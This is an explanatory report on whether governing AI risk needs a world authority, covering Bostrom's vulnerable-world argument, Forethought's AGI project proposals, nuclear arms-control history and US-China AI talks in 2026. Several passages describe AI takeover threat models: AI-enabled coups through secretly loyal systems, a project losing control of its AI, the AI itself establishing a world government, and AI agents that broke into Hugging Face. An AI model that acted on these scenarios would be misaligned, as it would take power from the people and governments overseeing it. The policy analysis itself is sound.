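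Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

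Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of danger, which call for different remedies.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What would contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Intensive policing everywhere, with global governance to deal with states that refuse |
| Powerful states gain by doing something devastating | "Safe first strike" | Global governance |
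| Many people each gain by doing slight damage | "Worse global warming" | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| A technology has a disastrous flaw that nobody foresees | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution and research, if anything |

AI could contribute to several of these. A model that helped novices make a pandemic virus would belong in the top row. Bostrom groups a race to superintelligence with the first strike, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

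He then rules out other general remedies. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives fails against the easiest weapons unless it works on practically everyone. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the danger from such weapons by only 5% or 10%. He therefore concludes that a general ability to survive black balls requires both policing and global governance. He also warns against waiting for a black ball to appear, since states failed for decades to remove a nuclear danger they all acknowledged, and a new technology might leave them only days to act.

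Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he does not try to decide whether that reason outweighs the reasons against them. He suggests beginning with partial measures, such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories. His argument does not require a legitimate world government, because one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

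Bostrom's argument supports claim A, that managing AI risk requires an authority above states, less than it first appears to. He defines effective global governance by whether it achieves reliable cooperation even when states have strong reasons to cheat, so a treaty that did this would count. He is also asking what would protect civilisation against every possible black ball. Someone concerned only with AI, which depends on scarce chips, can look for a remedy specific to that technology.

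### What could go wrong

In FEE's *A Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* (2017), the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues against world government as a supporter of free trade and migration, not as a nationalist. People harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go, so they could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's summary of the essay puts it. Somin also expects voters to know even less about a world government than they do about national ones. He sees no reason to assume that it would solve global problems better than a consortium of the major powers, which amounts to preferring claim B to claim A.

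Other countries limit the damage a bad government does in ways besides offering an escape. Bostrom points out in his essay on singletons that rivals may overtake or invade a failing state, that their inventions spread to it, and that their success gives reformers something to copy. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives the example of the Soviet bloc, where reforms inspired by freer countries helped bring down the system. None of this could happen to a government that ruled everywhere, and such a government might also forbid the experiments that would show another way of life was better.

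In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers how long such a government could last. Totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when a committed leader died and a less committed one took over, and when their elites could see that freer countries were doing better. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare with, and new technology might solve the problem of succession. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He would raise this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. He acknowledged that these estimates involve guesswork (Econlib, 2008). The exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the last two shows how important he thinks it is to have more than one country.

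Abolishing separate states would not abolish war. Wendt says that a world state would treat secession as a crime, but armies could still fight over it, and civil wars can be as deadly as wars between states. China's Taiping civil war in the nineteenth century killed some 20 million people, roughly as many as the First World War. Wendt himself expects that a world state would break up if it denied some of its peoples equal recognition.

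Another objection is that a world government's mistakes would apply everywhere at once. This is a serious problem when people could otherwise recover and learn from mistakes. If one country bans a useful medical AI, its neighbours can show that the ban was wrong, but under a worldwide ban no country could provide that evidence. When a mistake would cause an irreversible disaster, however, having many independent decision-makers is more dangerous. If ten states each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a fatal system to be safe, the chance that at least one launches it is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single authority with equally good judgement. A world government would therefore be safest if it decided only a few irreversible questions. It would still offer no protection from a flaw that all the experts had missed.

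### What advanced AI changes

Hobbes's common power needs many loyal people to watch and punish everyone else. AI could do much of that work. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers see only the suspicious cases. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. Such a system would largely answer Kant's fear that laws weaken with distance.

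AI would make tyranny easier to establish and harder to end. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could remove that check. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him, someone could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that a government then adopts, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. AI systems also do not age or lose commitment to a cause, so the less committed successor who is Caplan's main hope might never take over.

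A world government could arise without anyone setting out to create one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how in *AGI and World Government* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Whoever runs the first project to build it decides what the system is trained to obey. If AGI then improves itself rapidly into superintelligence, the people running the project might be able to automate the economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up, which would leave them to decide what happened next.

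Each step could fail. Progress might hit bottlenecks, competitors might be close behind, or the project might lose control of its own system. Straus expects something like this loss of control, with the AI itself setting up the world government. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government could seize it. Other countries could also threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment to get a copy of the system. A seven-month lead like the recent American one would probably not be enough if AI kept improving steadily, but it might be if progress suddenly sped up a lot.

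### A shared project

Who controls the first AGI project matters a great deal if that project might become a world government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries vital to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would ban the training of frontier models outside the project.

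The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), deploying the model or changing what it is trained to obey would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to kill switches for the data centres, to stop the United States from taking over. To avoid determining the world's constitution by accident, the arrangement would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

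In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a simple argument for sharing control. Suppose a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such leaders all had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Under the proposed rules for major decisions, an American leader would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, which gives a chance of about 0.2% under the same assumptions.

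But that calculation treats the leaders as independent, although political movements spread across borders. One reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, objected that the democracies might become a single political arena with a single point of failure, and wanted a design that could survive several failures at once. The safeguards would also have to work against a government with half the data centres on its soil.

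China is the larger difficulty. The proposal encourages China to join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and promises to respect their sovereignty. China would have to trust those promises even though the project might soon be able to disarm it. Forethought acknowledges that the prospect of a world government could lead outsiders to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought considers it less feasible. The shared project might therefore protect its members from an American dictatorship without ending the rivalry between the United States and China, which is the most dangerous one.

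### An authority over AI alone

A world authority could have power over one subject and leave everything else to states. Bostrom's argument requires no more than this, since it supports institutions that prevent civilisation-scale disasters and does not address tax, schools or most crime. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a still narrower proposal to limit only the most dangerous AI capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether developers could separate the dangerous capabilities from the helpful ones.

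Much of the case against a world government would not apply to such an authority. People could still move between countries with different laws, and states could still copy each other's successes. If the authority banned something useful, the loss would be limited to one field, though nobody could lawfully try what was banned to show that the ban was a mistake.

How well a world government limited to governing AI would guard against tyranny depends on whether it builds AI or only restricts it. By Forethought's reasoning, if it owned the world's only superintelligence, its authority over AI would give it power over everything else. Anyone who seized a body that could only inspect data centres and stop training runs would gain much less power. That body could still become oppressive if dangerous AI came to need so little hardware that inspectors had to watch private homes. How far states would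 have to open their territory to inspection is already a difficult question.

The limited authority would also need some way to make the United States or China obey. If it had enough force of its own to coerce a nuclear power, it could use that force to govern other matters too, and most of the objections to a world government would apply to it. If it relied on national armies, as Wendt suggests a world state could, the strongest armies would belong to the states it most needed to restrain. Unless one power came to dominate the rest, an authority weak enough to be safe could act only as long as the major powers consented.

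## How were earlier dangerous technologies governed without a world government?

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, then the only ones in existence, if other states would accept an authority with worldwide power over atomic energy only. The Soviet Union refused. Since then states have dealt with dangerous technologies through treaties, threats and some luck. Their record is the best evidence on whether a world authority, or an agreement among the major powers, is necessary.

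### The Baruch Plan

Scientists were asking for international control of the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Bohr left Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt saw him mainly as a possible security risk.

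Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, where most members leaned towards Washington.

The American proposal began with a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The group included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and worked for a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department. The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, explains why they gave up on making inspection the main safeguard. If nations kept their own mines and plants, each would have reason to go as far towards a bomb as it could, and inspectors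 could not police that rivalry.

The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN do the dangerous work instead of national governments. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could still run research reactors and power plants under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any plant able to make bomb material would be illegal if the authority did not run it, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

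President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about punishment, but Baruch made it central. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said there must be no veto to protect them. He argued that there would be no time to debate, since a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

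The order of the steps mattered at least as much as the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan started with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system was working. The United States could therefore learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

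Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse, with disarmament first and measures to check compliance later. Each side therefore wanted the other to take the dangerous step first. Under Gromyko's proposal, states would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

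The Soviet position softened a little. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, with commentary by the historian David Holloway, show Stalin approving a proposal in November for permanent international inspection bodies. By December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, according to Kihss (1946), a dispatch to the *New York Herald Tribune* reprinted in *1946*. Baruch refused to compromise on punishment. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil supported him in demanding an immediate showdown.

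The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It sent the plan to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Talks continued into 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, as Signore Galilei recounts in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026). According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the superpowers' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

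### Could it have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and most did not fear an arms race because they expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

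Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, an underlying problem that better diplomacy could not have removed.

Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was and whether different leaders would have mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed his version as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan an early and serious attempt. Both may be partly right, since Oppenheimer's group believed in its scheme and the administration had lost hope by mid-1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt would probably have handled atomic diplomacy differently had he lived, but Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman was at first more willing to cooperate than Roosevelt had been at the end. Vladislav Zubok speculates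 that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Holloway warns against reading too much into the cables, since Stalin followed the talks closely but may have wanted only to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw several lessons for other powerful technologies, while admitting that this is a single case. The most encouraging is that a proposal most people would have thought absurd in 1944 was official American policy by 1946. But support for it was thin. Supporters included realists like Baruch, who wanted a deal only if the United States gave up nothing substantial, and support weakened as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Scientists, the strongest supporters, spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy within the United States.

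Governments also misjudged which secrets mattered. Groves supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States had built the bomb, to justify the project's cost and mark the limits of what people could reveal about it. He thought, wrongly, that it would be of little use to the Soviets, whose secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

No authority above states ever controlled nuclear weapons, and the superpowers reached no major agreement on them until 1963, when they banned most kinds of test. There was still no nuclear war. This is some evidence against the claim that a dangerous technology needs an authority above states, and also against the need for great-power agreement. The evidence is limited because the world came close to war over Cuba in 1962, and avoiding war does not show that the risk was low.

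The superpowers eventually limited their own arsenals. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, contrasts Baruch's failure with the SALT agreements, the first of which came in 1972. By then each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so the rivals could check a limit without sending anyone in or handing over a list of targets, even though they still did not trust each other.

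### Seven cases compared

Later treaties varied in whether the major powers joined, how anyone checked on members, and what cheating cost.

| Case | Did the major powers agree? | Who verified? | What did a violator lose? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | The proposed authority | On paper, swift punishment with no veto | An arms race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes, though China and France joined only in 1992 | IAEA inspectors | Nuclear trade, and possibly more under UN sanctions | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
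| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Nobody | Reputation, if caught | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Members' own reports, and scientists sampling the air | Trade in the banned chemicals | A nearly complete phase-out |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | In practice, but not in law | A worldwide network of sensors | Nothing under the treaty, which is not in force | Only North Korea has openly tested since 1998 |
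| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | No | Members' own reports, and campaigners | Reputation | Much less use, then withdrawals |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | No | The IAEA, for members without such weapons | Reputation | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nearest thing to a success in governing nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Fewer did, though alliances and American pressure deserve some of the credit. Inspection also had serious gaps. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty, and inspectors, who could visit only declared sites, missed it until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The two superpowers agreed mostly on denying weapons to other countries. If the precedent holds for AI,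 Washington and Beijing may find it easier to keep dangerous systems from third parties than to restrain themselves.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that great-power agreement is not enough to govern a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not admit the leak until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. AI companies could plausibly raise the same objection to inspections.

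The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has the best record of any of these treaties. According to *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, it phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so staying outside became more expensive with every country that joined. From the early 1990s, a fund paid poorer members' costs. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

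The ozone problem may also have been unusually easy to solve. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a research review, calls a problem "benign" when states want the same thing, and mentions that some analysts consider ozone benign for the European Community. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so governments did not have to ask people to give up refrigerators.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take legal effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and the holdouts include the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the major powers have long refrained from open nuclear tests. They had already learned a great deal from earlier explosions, sensors would probably detect a new one, and each knew that the others might test in response. This restraint rests more on matching national policies than on a binding rule,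 but it still counts as great-power agreement in the broad sense. It is also easy to reverse. In October 2025, President Trump called for the United States to resume testing.

Treaties without the major powers have done more to limit landmines than nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, but the stigma it created spread beyond its members, and the United States largely stopped using the mines, which were of limited value to a rich army. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines seem more useful, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty. The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons has more than seventy members, none of which had nuclear weapons when they joined. If governments consider frontier AI vital to their security, a ban made without its leading developers would probably turn out more like the nuclear ban than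 the landmine ban.

None of the seven cases had a functioning authority above states, so the successes among them weaken the claim that such an authority is always necessary. They are weaker evidence against the need for great-power agreement, since the two strongest treaties had it.

### What 224 studies found

Because anyone can choose case histories to suit a conclusion, Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to collect every quantitative study of what treaties had achieved. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on the work, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022 as "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

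*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the method for policymakers. The team included only treaties with more than two parties, converted each study's results to a common statistical scale, and compared six subject areas. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed comparisons by subject and by enforcement among the planned analyses, which makes it less likely that they searched the data for a striking pattern.

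Only trade and finance treaties had measurable success in achieving their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed none. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for violating them. One of the largest reductions in child labour was associated with a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

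Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature that seemed to help was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, and effects looked larger when researchers measured them from signing than from later legal steps.

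These findings fit the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention fairly well. They also suggest that a voluntary AI declaration whose main provision is a duty to report might achieve little. But states choose which treaties to join, which seriously weakens the evidence.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 states never wanted a certain weapon, and the other 20 have it. All 80 join a ban, along with 10 of the 20, and the treaty persuades 5 of those 10 to disarm. Only 5 of the 90 members now have the weapon, while all 10 outsiders do. A careless researcher who assumed that members would otherwise have armed like the outsiders would credit the treaty with keeping 85 states unarmed, when it had changed the behaviour of only 5.

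Statisticians call this selection bias, and they can correct for it only partly, because they cannot see everything that leads a government to sign. Jana von Stein argued that selection explained much of an apparent treaty effect that Beth Simmons had found. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins reply that a treaty can both screen out states that would not comply and constrain those that join, as the treaty in the invented example does.

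Bias can also make a treaty look useless when things would have been worse without it, because governments tend to write treaties about stubborn problems. A treaty with nearly universal membership leaves few outsiders for comparison, and nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented. Failing to measure an effect therefore doesn't show that a treaty had none, especially if it was meant to stop rare disasters.

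Selection also complicates the finding on enforcement, because states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. Adding penalties to a treaty they distrust could lead them to reject it, and Baruch's insistence on punishment at least gave Moscow a reason to refuse. For AI, both major powers may be willing to sign only a treaty without effective enforcement.

### Does it take a disaster?

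Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second, and he traces the IAEA to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If this is generally true, it is a problem for preventing loss of control over AI, because people might not recover from the first crisis.

The IAEA is a weaker example than it looks. It opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the more ambitious Baruch Plan had failed while the shock of the bomb was still fresh. Zaidi and Dafoe think the war and the bomb made radical ideas respectable, but evidently that was not enough to get the plan adopted.

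Governments reached other agreements without a disaster first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there. The Biological Weapons Convention followed President Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American offensive programme. Chesterman himself describes the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. Scientists had announced the alarming discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two years earlier, but governments acted before its cause was conclusively proven.

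His claim fits the largest institutions better. The League and the UN were attempts to reorganise world politics, and both came out of wars that had killed tens of millions. For a treaty on one technology, alarm over a near miss or a convincing scientific warning seems to be enough. If so, a world authority over AI would probably have to wait for a catastrophe, but an agreement between the United States and China might not. Crises are also so common in history that almost any institution will have followed one, so the pattern would appear to some extent even if crises had no effect.

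### Where AI differs

AI has not caused a disaster as visible to the public as the bombing of Hiroshima. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning to specialists, but it caused no destruction that the public could see. Zaidi and Dafoe list the lack of such a disaster among many differences between AI and nuclear technology, most of which make AI harder to govern.

Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in the 1940s, but private companies develop most frontier AI. Chesterman notes that a few of these companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He adds that states still have formidable powers over companies and their markets. The Montreal Protocol also had to change what private firms did, but those firms could sell substitute chemicals, while no safer product yet offers what frontier AI does.

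Restraint is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons because AI is commercially valuable. Only governments have a use for atomic bombs, whereas the same AI model might write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a power grid's defences. Inspectors would find it hard to separate the dangerous use from the profitable one, and a state that gave up the technology would lose both. Once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

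Treaties are slow compared with AI development. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. A treaty that defined dangerous AI by one year's models could be out of date before enough states ratified it. The Acheson-Lilienthal group foresaw a milder form of this problem and wanted its proposed authority to keep re-examining the line between dangerous and safe activities. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty.

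Climate change is another common comparison, and usually a discouraging one. Chesterman describes it as a slow crisis in which action is still difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus, whereas AI is moving fast and has no consensus. The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because an AI agreement would have far fewer actors to restrain. Greenhouse gases come from farms, power stations and vehicles in every country, while only a handful of companies can train a frontier model.

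Some of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe identified in 2021 between AI and the early nuclear case have since weakened. They wrote that AI was much more open than early nuclear technology and that relations between the great powers were less hostile than in 1946. The leading American companies now keep their best models' weights secret, and the US government restricts China's access to advanced chips.

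Perhaps the biggest practical difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that software is easy to copy. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which the IAEA can weigh and check against a country's records. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, then make any number of further copies. The chips needed to train and run large models are easier to count, so proposals for an AI version of the IAEA usually start with them. But chips are improving quickly, and developers keep getting the same performance from fewer of them, so a limit that covered every dangerous system one year might miss some the next.

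## How far do the United States and China agree on AI risk?

The American and Chinese governments first agreed in public about AI risk in November 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure to control them, but they accepted no limit on what anyone could build.

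American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first governmental talks devoted to AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and no second round followed. The two countries reached a more definite agreement in Lima that November, when, according to both governments, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that Biden, who would leave office two months later, considered open lines of communication vital to managing the rivalry.

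### The road to Washington

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced a few days later that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. The White House had other priorities, and promised "Historic Deals" for American workers, farmers and industry in the full title of its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May. Neither government signed anything on AI guardrails, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

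In July, Reuters reported that the United States and China would meet in September to discuss the risks of frontier models, which would be their first such dialogue under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). They met a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, during trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

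Finance and trade officials are a slightly odd choice to handle AI talks. In Geneva, the United States sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The new arrangement has an advantage because Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have their presidents' attention. But it also makes it easier for either side to grant or withhold cooperation on AI safety depending on what happens to tariffs and rare earths.

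In his opening remarks on a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", ABC News reported. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report that ChinaTechNews republished. The two leaders nevertheless agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

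### One agreement in two versions

The two governments issued separate statements instead of a joint text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American statement from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese statement in English.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
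| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The American and Chinese announcements are almost identical in substance but use different names for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials do not seem to have adopted the term. It does not appear in Xinhua's announcement, and the Foreign Ministry still referred to "artificial intelligence" at its press conferences afterwards.

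The ambiguity of "superintelligence" is probably harmless while the two governments are only talking, but it would matter a great deal in a rule. A ban on deploying untested "superintelligence" would cover no present system under the word's usual meaning, but every chatbot under the Trump administration's.

The agreement has no legal force. Neither government described it as a treaty, and either could abandon it without breaking international law. The Chinese statement was one page long and "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report.

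The missing details matter most for the incident channel, which some have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would warrant a call or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent said in November that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Washington and Moscow were more precise in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war.

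If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, a quick call from Washington might have persuaded Beijing that this was a company's experiment gone wrong and not an attack by the American state. But OpenAI disclosed the July incident five days after Hugging Face did, and the US government cannot warn Beijing about an incident that nobody has reported to it. A channel between governments can therefore work quickly only if rules make companies report incidents to them quickly. Beijing would also have to believe Washington, which could be difficult because a government that had launched such an attack on purpose would have every reason to call it an accident.

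### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not specifically defined it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" deserves little weight until one of the governments says what the guardrails are.

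Bessent gave a more definite account the next day in a CNBC interview reported by Reuters (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement in three slightly different ways: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

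The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the other two might not. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved but has little control. The new commitment extends well beyond nuclear weapons, but the best public evidence for it is a television interview with one side's finance minister.

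Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly in Shenzhen, but their countries' disputes over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it could rent in data centres abroad. Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

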